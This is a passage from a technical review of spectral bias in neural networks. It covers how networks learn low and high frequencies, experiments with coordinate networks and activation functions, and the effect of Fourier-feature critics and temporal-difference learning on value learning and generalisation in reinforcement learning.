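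If the points lie at $x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5$ and so on, the fast wave is zero at every point, so $\sin(\pi x) + \sin(10\pi x)$ fits the data exactly and leaves no error for gradient descent to correct. The formula of Jacot and colleagues predicts this. The network still learns low frequencies first, but that order affects only what it adds during training.

Ramasinghe and colleagues had no simple way to start an image classifier from a high-frequency function, so they first trained each network on randomly shuffled labels. They then trained it on the correct labels and compared it with a network trained on the correct labels from random weights. They did this with nine image classifiers, without data augmentation, and every network reached 100% accuracy on its training images. The table gives test accuracies for some of the classifiers.

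| Network | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, shuffled-label start | CIFAR-100, random start | CIFAR-100, shuffled-label start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88.2% | 71.6% | 56.9% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 62.7% | 54.4% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet | 86.7% | 80.9% | 57.8% | 46.6% |
| ConvMixer | 86.7% | 49.3% | 61.2% | 26.4% |

Starting from weights trained on shuffled labels lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 37 percentage points across all nine networks. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 66.9% to 49.2%. Each comparison used the same architecture and training images and reached the same final training accuracy, so gradient descent does not guarantee that convolutional networks generalise well, whatever order it learns frequencies in.

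It is less certain that high frequencies caused the damage, because training on shuffled labels also changes the size of the weights and leaves the network with features suited to memorising individual images. To confirm that this training raised the frequency, Ramasinghe and colleagues measured how steeply the output changed with the pixels, and found larger gradients. But a function can be steep without having a high frequency, since multiplying a linear function by ten makes it ten times as steep without adding any oscillation.

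### Networks that map positions to brightness

The order of learning can be separated more cleanly from good generalisation in coordinate networks. A coordinate network represents a single picture by taking a position as input and outputting the brightness or colour there. Its input space is the picture itself, so in this special case function frequency and image frequency are the same. These networks are fully connected, not convolutional.

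A ReLU network learns fine detail too slowly for this job, so researchers replace its activation functions with sine waves or Gaussian curves, or encode the position as a set of waves. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks on a sum of six waves, and all three learned the lower frequencies earlier. They then trained each type on eight points from a smooth curve. The ReLU network fitted a smooth curve through the points at every depth they tried. The fits from the other two became more erratic with more layers, even though those networks also have a spectral bias.

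They also offer a proof that spectral bias is universal. For any network trained by gradient descent on data in a bounded region, the rate at which training changes a frequency approaches zero as the frequency goes to infinity. This is a weak form of the claim. It rules out equal rates at all frequencies, but it doesn't show that a network learns frequency 5 before frequency 10, or how much the speeds differ.

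The difference in speed between low and high frequencies also mattered. Ramasinghe and colleagues started two Gaussian networks from low-frequency functions, giving one small random weights and first training the other on a constant. Only the first produced a smooth curve. In the second, the high frequencies began to change before the low ones had converged.

Ramasinghe, Macdonald and Lucey (2022), in *On the Frequency-Bias of Coordinate-MLPs*, worked out why adding capacity for high frequencies can also damage low ones. With the activation function $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$ and fixed weights, the amplitude that one hidden unit contributes at frequency $k$ is proportional to

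$$\sigma\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2k^2}$$

if its input weight is 1. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the amplitude at $k = 1$ from about three billionths to 0.08, but lowers the amplitude at frequency zero from 1 to 0.1. Suitable weights could restore the balance. In their experiments, ordinary training did not find such weights.

They tested the consequences on pictures, giving the network dense samples of the left half but only 10% of the pixels in the right half. The table shows how accurately a Gaussian network reconstructed each part, in decibels (higher is better).

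| Setting | Dense half | Sparse half | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for low frequencies | 30.1 | 22.5 | 27.7 |
| Tuned for high frequencies | 33.4 | 18.1 | 22.8 |
| With an explicit smoothness penalty | 33.1 | 23.3 | 30.2 |

Retuning the network for high frequencies improved the results in the dense half but multiplied the squared error in the sparse half by about 2.7. The penalty in the last row, which discourages large changes in the last hidden layer between nearby positions, fixed most of the problem. The network could therefore represent a good solution, but gradient descent did not reach it without an explicit regulariser.

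### The preference before training

If gradient descent doesn't guarantee a smooth function, the preference for one may come partly from the architecture. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this by leaving out training altogether. They filled fully connected networks with random weights, evaluated them on a grid of 64 by 64 points with two inputs, and took the Fourier transform of the result. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency, weighted by amplitude:

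$$C = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$. A function with amplitude 3 at frequency 1 and amplitude 1 at frequency 9 has a complexity of $(3 + 9)/4 = 3$. They also measured how well polynomials of low degree describe the function and how far a compression program can shrink its list of outputs. The measures largely agreed.

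Random ReLU networks almost always computed low-frequency functions, at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Weight size affects ReLU networks less because, ignoring biases, multiplying a ReLU's input by six only multiplies its output by six, whereas the same change makes the bend in a tanh six times as sharp.

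*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* takes the seemingly opposite view that the kinks in ReLU weaken spectral bias. Both views can be right because a tanh network with small weights is very smooth, while one with large weights can vary much faster than a ReLU network.

Connections that skip layers kept complexity low, while multiplying one internal signal by another raised it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, removed most of the effect of weight size. Width had no effect on complexity, although Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had found that wider networks learn high frequencies more readily. The same design choice can therefore affect the bias before training and the bias during training differently.

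Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. It is a sum of sine waves whose amplitudes and phases are the network's weights. After training by gradient descent on 40% of a photograph's pixels, it reproduced those pixels perfectly and gave essentially random values everywhere else. This fits Wang and Gu's result, in which models learned all frequencies at the same rate when their sine waves had equal size.

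Chiang and colleagues had earlier sampled weights at random, without gradient descent, to find networks that fitted the training data, and these networks also generalised well. According to Teney and colleagues, the result still holds with a different loss function but fails with the network that has no frequency preference. These experiments suggest that an architecture's preference for simple functions can be enough for good generalisation, at least in small networks, and that gradient descent is not enough without this preference.

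### Does the starting point or the architecture matter more?

Teney and colleagues dispute the conclusion that Ramasinghe and colleagues drew about initialisation. They argue that the architecture favours a certain level of complexity, which appears both before and after training, and that a complex function at the start does not cause a complex function at the end.

Part of their evidence comes from shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks that had learned a detailed picture went back to low-frequency functions, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of their complexity. So a ReLU network seems to store high frequencies in precise combinations of weights, as Rahaman and colleagues also concluded.

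Teney and colleagues also trained networks on high-frequency two-dimensional waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The ReLU networks at first kept some of the high-frequency waves, but these disappeared with enough further training. Teney and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments were too short, though they describe their own results as preliminary.

In the linearised theory, more training alone never removes a leftover wave that is zero at every training point, as $\sin(10\pi x)$ can be, because the wave causes no training error. If the new training data cover the input space more densely, the wave does cause errors and gradient descent removes it. Whether a bad start persists may therefore depend on how much of the input space the data cover. Photographs cover very little of their input space, so the low accuracies after training on shuffled labels might persist, but neither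 group tested convolutional networks for long enough to find out.

### When more complex functions do better

If good generalisation depends on a match between the architecture and the task, a weaker preference for simplicity should sometimes help. Teney and colleagues tested this with a modular arithmetic task. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether their sum, modulo $M$, is at most $M/2$. The smaller $M$ is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. A fully connected ReLU network fit the training data for $M = 10$, 7 and 4, but generalised only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation. The best value of this constant was larger for smaller $M$.

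In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation function. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to lower the loss on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the result would not suit only one run.

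The researchers measured complexity by adding up the rises and falls of the output along a line between two training examples. An output that goes from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3. Their networks were fully connected, even for images.

On four image classification datasets, including CIFAR-10, the search barely improved on ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it found a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles GELU, a widely used activation function. Starting from zero, it found wave-like functions that did about as well, so ReLU is a good choice for these tasks but not the only one. Accuracy did not clearly correlate with complexity.

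The result changed when the researchers had the network output the class number as a single value instead of a probability for each class. With the same images and correct answers, the learned activations clearly beat ReLU, and more complex functions were more accurate. The best level of smoothness therefore depends on how the answer is encoded as well as on the image dataset.

The search helped on other kinds of problem as well:

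- On 16 datasets of tables, such as credit records, fully connected ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees. Learned activations closed the gap, and the best level of complexity varied from one dataset to another.
- On pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which gave away the label in training, the ReLU network used only the digit. When only the photograph was informative, it did no better than chance. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network use them more, but with long enough training it still came to rely mainly on the digits.
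- On addition modulo 27, the network with a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as the ReLU network.

These gains do not all come from complexity. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity. Because the search optimises accuracy directly, it can also change other properties of the function that help.

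Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made a similar change in much larger networks, including two ResNets from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They replaced ReLU with a smoother version and trained the networks further on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, a moderate amount of smoothing raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set and from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set with a slightly different distribution. But accuracy under one standard adversarial attack fell from 41% to 27%. The best amount of smoothing also depended on the dataset, and was lower for photographs from wildlife cameras than for CIFAR-10.

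Chang and colleagues interpret the smoother activation as strengthening simplicity bias because it made the networks less sensitive to high *image* frequencies relative to low ones. They also measured how much the output rose and fell along lines between images, which is closer to function frequency. For ResNet-50, that score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every level of smoothing, so accuracy improved without any clear change in how smoothly the output varied between images.

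## Does the bias help or harm value learning in reinforcement learning?

Spectral bias can harm value learning by blurring sharp differences in value, and it can help by keeping the critic from fitting the errors in its own targets. Which effect is larger depends on the task, and the best-known experiments have conflicting results. Temporal-difference learning also influences the order in which frequencies are learned, and can cancel or reverse the usual progression from low to high. Most of the evidence comes from fully connected networks that receive joint positions and velocities instead of images. In this section, "frequency" means function frequency unless stated otherwise.

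### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

Temporal-difference targets include the critic's own predictions, so they contain its errors. If the prediction for the next state is 0.3 too high, the target for the current state is almost 0.3 too high. Gradient descent then moves the current prediction towards the wrong value, and the error can spread to the previous state.

The neural tangent kernel shows how this affects the order of learning. Put the critic's predictions for all states into a vector $V$ and the kernel values into a matrix $K$. With fixed targets $y$ and a learning rate of 1, the predictions change at the rate $K(y - V)$. In temporal-difference learning, the targets are $R + \gamma P V$, so the rate is

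$$\frac{dV}{dt} = K\,(R + \gamma P V - V)$$

Here $R$ lists the expected reward in each state, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The speed of learning now depends on how the agent moves through its environment as well as on the network.

This equation assumes a fixed policy and an update on every state at once. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) derived a solution for very wide networks that allows the training batches and targets to change over time. They tested it on a deterministic grid, which is very different from a convolutional agent learning from a screen.

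### Why value functions can have high frequencies

A simple environment can have a complicated value function. Suppose the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and the next state is $f(s) = 1 - |2s - 1|$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The reward two steps ahead is then $f(f(s))$, which has two peaks, and the reward $n$ steps ahead has $2^{n-1}$ peaks. The value function is the sum of these rewards, weighted by $\gamma^n$. The term five steps ahead has 16 peaks, and its weight is 0.03 if $\gamma = 0.5$ but 0.59 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

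In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) studied problems with two actions, each of which moved the agent according to a random zigzag function with ten kinks. Averaged over many such problems, the optimal value function had more high-frequency content when the horizon was longer or when the discount factor was raised from 0.1 to 0.99. This effect depends on the environment. If the next state were $s/2$, where $s$ is the current state, every future reward would be a smooth function of $s$, and a longer horizon would add no oscillation.

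They then trained a fully connected ReLU network with four layers of 400 units on one of these problems. After 400 passes through the data, it badly underfitted the value function. The same network also underfitted when they trained it directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A 12-layer network underfitted too. The four-layer network did fit well after 2,000 passes, so it could represent the function but learned it slowly, as spectral bias predicts.

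An agent rarely has time to train its critic to convergence, because it alternates between collecting experience and training. Yang and colleagues compare this to early stopping. If the rapid variation is real signal, as it is in their noise-free problem, stopping early prevents the critic from learning some of it.

To remedy this, they replaced the first layer with Fourier features. Each unit in this layer computes $\sin(w\cdot x + c)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ and $c$ start at random values and change during training. The bandwidth setting controls the initial size of $w$. A larger bandwidth gives higher-frequency waves and raises the kernel eigenvalues for high frequencies. With this layer, a four-layer network fitted the value function after 400 passes.

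### Interference between states

Yang and colleagues also argue that Fourier features make bootstrapping more stable. In an ordinary ReLU network, a training step on one state changes the predictions for many others, an effect called interference. This is how the network generalises in supervised learning, but in temporal-difference learning it also changes the targets, because they are computed from the network's own predictions.

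Suppose the critic trains on state 1, which leads to state 2 with no reward, and its prediction for state 1 is below the target. Let $K(1,1) = 1$ and $K(1,2) = 0.9$, as in the earlier example of two similar inputs. A step that raises the critic's prediction for state 1 by 0.1 also raises its prediction for state 2 by 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target rises by 0.089, so the gap closes by only 0.011. If $K(1,2)$ were 2, the target would rise by 0.198 and the gap would widen at every step.

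To say how much interference is safe, they use a theorem that Joshua Achiam and colleagues proved in 2019. With a small enough learning rate, the predictions converge to the correct values if every state-action pair $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \rho_j\,|K_{ij}| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\rho_i\,K_{ii}$$

where $\rho_j$ is how often pair $j$ appears in training. If all pairs are equally common and $\gamma = 0.99$, the combined influence of all other pairs must be at most 0.5% of a pair's influence on itself. A critic that met this condition would hardly generalise at all. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and ordinary critics often learn without meeting it.

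Fourier features with a large bandwidth make the kernel more local and so reduce interference. Yang and colleagues tested them on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. The agents received joint and velocity readings and learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains its critic on stored past experience. Fourier features helped on the more complex tasks and made little difference on the simpler ones. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, the network with Fourier features matched the ordinary one with a sixth as many updates, which cut training time by 32%.

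The benefit came from using Fourier features in the critic. Using them only there worked as well as using them in both networks, while using them only in the policy gave no improvement over the ordinary network.

A stability test removed the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that many algorithms use to compute targets. Ordinary critics then failed on all eight tasks. The paper's main text describes only minor losses for Fourier features on seven of the eight, but its detailed results show unchanged performance on two tasks, worse performance on three, and a failure to learn on the other three.

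### A similar layer for filtering noise

A year earlier, Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, had proposed nearly the same layer for the opposite reason. They argued that bootstrapped targets are noisy because transitions can be random, training uses a sample of stored experience, and updates on some states change predictions for others. If this noise has higher frequencies than the true value function, a critic that learns low frequencies first will filter out much of it. In their view, the spectral bias of ordinary ReLU networks is too weak, so they fit too much of the noise.

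Their layer outputs $\sin(2\pi Bx)$, $\cos(2\pi Bx)$ and the original input $x$. The entries of $B$ start at random values with standard deviation $\sigma$ and then change during training. For a simplified two-layer version of the network, whose waves are $\sin(Bx)$ and $\cos(Bx)$, they derived the kernel for two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other:

$$K = (1+\cos\theta)\,e^{-\sigma^2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

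If $\sigma = 1$, a training step on one input changes the output for an input 30 degrees away by 82% as much as it changes the output for the trained input. If $\sigma = 10$, the change is only about a millionth as large as the change for the trained input. A small $\sigma$ therefore favours smooth functions, while a large one allows the critic to learn each state almost separately.

Li and Pathak chose values of $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.01 for the control tasks with joint and velocity readings. Their agents learned clearly faster than agents with ordinary networks on six of eight tasks, and slightly faster on the other two. When they added random noise to the targets, their critics lost less performance than ordinary ones. The gain came from the critic, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, and most of it remained when they removed the target network, except on a humanoid robot with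 many joints.

They also tried the new layer with PPO, an algorithm that trains on fresh experience and relies less on bootstrapped predictions. The layer gave no consistent gain, which fits their account. It would also fit Yang and colleagues' account, since an agent that depends less on its critic should suffer less when the critic underfits.

Some of their other results favour high frequencies. In one, they trained a fully connected network directly on the true values of a grid world with narrow paths between patches of lava. The network blurred the values of safe and dangerous squares together, whereas Fourier features with $\sigma = 3$ reproduced the values exactly. The noise and the underfitting are both real problems, but each demonstration used a task in which only one of them could occur.

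They also proved that their critic meets the stability condition of Achiam and colleagues if $\sigma$ is large enough. In the control tasks, however, small values of $\sigma$ worked best. They note that the theorem assumes the stored experience covers every possible transition. The mismatch between the theorem and the results is evidence that reduced interference alone does not explain the gains.

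### The tests with images

Both groups extended their layer to convolutional networks with a filter one pixel wide. The filter combines the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, and the sine function then makes the result oscillate as the pixel's colour changes. The layer therefore affects function frequency, which is how fast the network's output can vary as each pixel changes. It does not directly select an image frequency, because the filter does not compare neighbouring pixels.

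Li and Pathak tested four control tasks, with $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They gave the ordinary convolutional network an extra layer so that both networks had the same number of weights. The agents with Fourier features learned much faster, and the gain was larger than with joint readings. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. With their layer, performance stayed within the ordinary network's normal range but varied less from run to run.

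These are the most relevant results for convolutional agents, but they don't show which frequencies a critic should favour. The two groups used different base algorithms, and both used image augmentation, which has its own effects. Neither measured the frequency content of the learned value function in these tests. In Li and Pathak's image agents, the standard deviation of $B$ rose to about 0.5 during training, so a layer that started with low frequencies did not keep them.

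### Where the two designs end up

In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) asked why two nearly identical layers should help for opposite reasons. They trained both layers from a range of initial bandwidths on three control tasks, using only joint and velocity readings as input and changing only the critic. Unless the initial bandwidth was very high, both layers ended with similar frequencies, much higher than those they started with.

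In the published settings, the initial bandwidth does little to distinguish the two designs. On a running task with a two-legged robot, Yang and colleagues used an initial bandwidth of 0.001. Li and Pathak's setting for the same robot corresponds to about 0.06 on that scale, so the design meant to favour low frequencies started with frequencies about 60 times as high. Both designs ended with a bandwidth near 2.

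This makes it doubtful that Li and Pathak's critic networks stayed smooth, but the argument about noise could still apply early in training, when targets are least reliable and most of the gain appears. Li and Pathak suggest that higher frequencies may be useful later, when there is more data.

The measurement also covers only the critic's first layer. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted how many wavelengths each unit in that layer passes through over a batch of data. They treated more than a quarter of a wavelength as high frequency because that is roughly comparable to a ReLU's single bend. Later layers can combine fast waves into a slow function, or slow waves into a faster one. The average-frequency measure that Teney and colleagues used for random networks would apply to the whole function, and *SimBa* (2024), a method for enlarging reinforcement-learning networks, uses a similar measure.

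To find out how the faster waves affect behaviour, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added random noise to the observations of trained agents on all eight tasks. With a medium amount of noise, agents whose critics used Fourier features did no better than those with ReLU critics, and sometimes did worse. Late in training on the four-legged robot's running task, the Fourier agents scored about 250 and the ReLU agents about 400, although the Fourier agents had scored higher when there was little noise. The policy was an ordinary ReLU network in both cases, so the critic must have influenced behaviour through training, presumably by teaching the policy to react to small differences between states.

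They also measured how far the noise moved the outputs of the critic's first layer. The published averages are 209 for Fourier features and 40 for ReLU, a ratio of about five, but these figures appear to come from the wrong table. Many of the ReLU distances are whole numbers close to the number of inputs, with no variation between runs, while a neighbouring table of effective ranks contains values below 1, which a count of dimensions should not have. If the two tables were swapped, the average distances would be 26.6 and 9.6, a ratio of nearly three. The paper's formula also squares the distances, so the Fourier outputs may have moved less than twice as far as the ReLU outputs. They moved farther under all of these readings.

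Weight decay recovered part of the lost robustness. With it, Fourier features matched plain ReLU critics on six of the eight tasks under medium noise and were ahead early in training on two. But weight decay also improved the ReLU critics, which then did at least as well as Fourier features on every task. In March 2025, Mavor-Parker and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the experiments that had mistakenly applied weight decay to the plain ReLU critics.

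These results suggest that faster waves speed up learning but make the agent more sensitive to small changes in its input. The best balance differs between tasks. Yang and colleagues' best bandwidths ranged from 0.0001 to 0.003. Results also differed between tasks in the polynomial experiments of *Beyond ReLU*, but these used only three runs per setting. On the harder task, the small lead of the higher-frequency features over an ordinary network was within the variation between runs.

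*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the relation between complexity and performance depends on the task, but it measured complexity with an entropy based on effective rank, not with function frequency.

### When temporal-difference learning fits rapid variation first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that temporal-difference learning itself favours value functions that vary rapidly. They call a value function smooth if it changes little, on average, from one state to the next one the agent reaches. This is smoothness over time, which can differ from smoothness over observations. In a game, the screens on either side of a door may look completely different even though the agent moves between them in one step.

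Start with a table that stores a separate prediction for every state, so that there is no network and no spectral bias. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error in that component shrinks as

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)\,t}$$

A constant function has $\lambda = 1$, and a function that switches sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their errors shrink at rates of 0.01 and 1.99, so the table learns the rapidly varying component 199 times as fast.

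This happens because an error shared by successive states also appears in the targets. If every prediction is 10 too low, every target is 9.9 too low, and the difference that drives learning is only 0.1. If the predictions are alternately 10 too low and 10 too high, each target is off by 9.9 in the opposite direction from its prediction, and the difference is 19.9. Training on complete observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets removes this effect, so the table learns all components at the same rate.

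A neural network adds its own bias toward functions that vary slowly between similar inputs. The two biases can oppose each other. For example, suppose the two inputs of the earlier kernel, which has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, are states that always lead to each other. Each component's learning rate is then its kernel eigenvalue multiplied by $1-\gamma\lambda$.

| Training method | Error shared by both states | Error with opposite signs |
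|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Temporal-difference, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Temporal-difference, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Temporal-difference, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.019 | 0.199 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the critic corrects the shared error about a tenth as fast as the other error, which reverses the usual order. The network and its kernel are the same in every row.

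The calculation changes with a target network. If the critic fits each frozen set of targets completely before the agent updates them, each round multiplies the error in a component by $\gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 0.99 for the constant function and −0.99 for the alternating one, so the error in both shrinks slowly, while the error in components with $\lambda$ near zero shrinks fastest. Real agents fall between this case and the previous one, so the reversed order is only a tendency.

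### Weaker generalisation between states

Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting rough targets early in training has a lasting effect on the network. In a small experiment, they trained networks first on high-frequency functions and then on a value function. The networks fitted the training states but predicted badly between them, much like the classifiers that Ramasinghe and colleagues had first trained on shuffled labels.

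To look for the same problem in full-size agents, they measured how much training on one state changes the predictions for others. For each transition in a stored set, they applied one training step and recorded the change in every prediction. The approximate rank of the matrix of changes, which they call the update rank, indicates how separately the network treats its states. The rank would be 1 if every step changed all the predictions in the same proportions, and as high as possible for a lookup table, where each step changes only one prediction.

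In convolutional agents that learned Atari games from the screen, the update rank rose well above that of an untrained network when rewards were frequent, so the agents had come to treat states more separately. The rank stayed low when there was no reward and therefore no rapid variation in the targets.

They also trained agents on ten levels of each Procgen game. When the policy and critic were separate networks, the critic had the highest update rank early in training, and the policies had the lowest. This supports the idea that bootstrapped targets, rather than reinforcement learning in general, weaken generalisation between states. However, update rank does not measure function frequency. A network with a high update rank can more easily learn an output that oscillates as the image changes, but its output need not do so.

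Weak interference can also keep temporal-difference learning stable. In a simulation with 50 states arranged in a circle, Lyle and colleagues trained simple kernels of different widths on 40 of the states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the widest kernel diverged under temporal-difference learning, but not when it trained on complete returns. Narrow kernels were stable and fitted the training states, but predicted zero for the other ten. A critic may therefore have to give up some generalisation to learn at all.

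### Training a fresh network on the finished policy

If the damage comes from the rough targets of early training, a new network that never trains on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with distillation, which trains a new "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a finished "teacher". The student's targets are fixed and involve no bootstrapping.

On four Atari games, the researchers compared students that copied the teacher's predicted values with students that copied its actions. Adding noise to the screen changed the chosen action less often for both kinds of student than for the teacher. The students that copied actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

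On Procgen, the teachers were PPO agents trained on ten levels per game, and the students learned to match the teachers' action probabilities. The students' generalisation gap was generally no larger than the teachers'. In five games (Bigfish, Caveflyer, Chaser, Climber and Bossfight), the students scored clearly higher than the teachers on unseen levels. The results varied considerably between games.

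These experiments tested image-based agents on new levels, so they provide direct evidence about generalisation but weaker evidence about why it improved. Distillation also made Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' image classifiers more accurate, even though those classifiers had not been trained with temporal-difference learning, so some of the improvement on Procgen may be a general benefit of training on another network's outputs. Lyle and colleagues did not measure the function frequency of the teachers' or students' policies.

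### Smoothing the problem by repeating actions

Changing the learning problem instead of the network can also reduce rapid variation. *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) does this by making the agent repeat each action several times before choosing again. The paper applies this method to successor representations, which predict how often the agent will visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these predictions by the rewards gives the value function, so an agent can reuse them when the rewards change.

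The method approximates the table of predicted visits by multiplying the outputs of two networks. The dimension of those outputs limits how many components the approximation can include. Repeating an action $k$ times replaces the one-step transition matrix for that action with its $k$th power, which turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda^k$. Short-lived components almost vanish as a result, while long-lived ones remain. With ten repeats, an eigenvalue of 0.99 becomes 0.90, 0.9 becomes 0.35, and 0.5 becomes 0.001.

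Azad and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from a signal. As in the work of Lyle and colleagues, frequency here refers to change from one state to the next, not across the input space or an image.

The experiments tested the method on three mazes and two tasks that involve moving objects. In a maze of four rooms, increasing the number of dimensions from 25 to 400 did not help an agent that chose a new action at every step, and it increased the difference between predictions and bootstrapped targets. Repeating actions improved performance, and about five to ten repeats worked best. Most runs used the agent's coordinates as input, but the results were similar when a convolutional encoder processed images.

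Smoother targets may not account for all of this gain, because repeating actions can also help an agent explore. Performance fell with too many repeats, as the predictions lost details the task required. Azad and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tasks that need almost instant reactions, since an agent that repeats an action ten times cannot respond to anything that happens during those repeats.

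## Does the bias help policies generalise to unseen images and levels?

Spectral bias might help policies generalise, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. Changing the architecture of a convolutional policy can change how well it plays unseen levels, even with no penalty term in the loss, so some implicit regularisation occurs in reinforcement learning. The experiments that showed this did not measure the frequency of the learned functions, and most of their results have other plausible explanations, such as the network being insensitive to where things are on the screen.

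### What a direct test would need

To test whether the bias helps, researchers would have to train convolutional agents on a fixed set of levels and save copies of the policy during training. For each copy, they would measure the generalisation gap and the function frequency of the action probabilities, perhaps along paths between game screens, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did for classifiers. They would also have to vary the strength of the spectral bias, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the gap changed too. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this, or even to have reported both measurements for the same convolutional policy.

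Both measurements depend on how the agent turns probabilities into actions. Suppose the agent can move only left or right, and the probability of moving left is 51% on one screen and 49% on a similar one. An agent that samples its actions behaves almost the same on both screens, but a greedy agent, which always takes the most probable action, reverses direction. The same network therefore gives a policy that varies slowly when actions are sampled and changes abruptly when they are chosen greedily.

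The choice of rule can also greatly change the measured performance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained convolutional agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 unseen levels under both rules. The table compares some of their scores on unseen levels with those of an agent that acts at random.

| Game | Random actions | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
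|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained networks score either five times or about half as much as random play, depending on the rule for choosing actions. A greedy agent may repeat a failing move forever where a random one would eventually escape, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In Heist, longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not improve the score on unseen levels. The agent learned something about its training levels, but the result shows no generalisation that spectral bias could explain.

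Keshari also checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and nine of those sampled actions without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. Most published generalisation gaps on Procgen were therefore measured with sampled actions, so a measurement of function frequency should use the action probabilities if it is to be compared with them.

### The nearest measurements

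Mavor-Parker and colleagues linked the frequency of a learned function to how well it generalises in a small supervised experiment. They trained networks to predict the true value function of mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and left some regions of the state space out of the training data. A ReLU network fitted the training regions smoothly and predicted well in the others. A network with high-frequency Fourier features fitted the training regions more precisely but failed in the others. The inputs were the car's position and velocity, not images, and the networks predicted values instead of choosing actions.

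Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed policies through training. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space and can bend only where two regions meet. They counted the boundaries along the path a simulated robot takes through its state space. For a two-legged running robot, the count along the finished policy's paths rose by only about 50% during training, and the other three tasks gave similar results. These policies therefore did not become much more finely divided as they learned, but the count is a poor measure of frequency because two neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. The policies were fully connected networks, and the study did not test them in new environments.

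For convolutional agents, the closest measurement is in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020), which introduced mixreg, a method that trains Procgen agents on blends of game screens. For a million pairs of screens $s_i$ and $s_j$, the researchers computed

$$\frac{\lVert f(s_i)-f(s_j)\rVert}{\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert}$$

where $f(s)$ is the list of features inside the network. The largest ratio was smaller with mixreg than with ordinary PPO, which they take as a sign of a smoother policy. Since mixreg changes the training data on purpose, the smoothness is not implicit. The ratio also measures steepness inside the network, which need not carry over to the policy. Halving every feature and doubling the weights of the next layer would halve the ratio and leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was.

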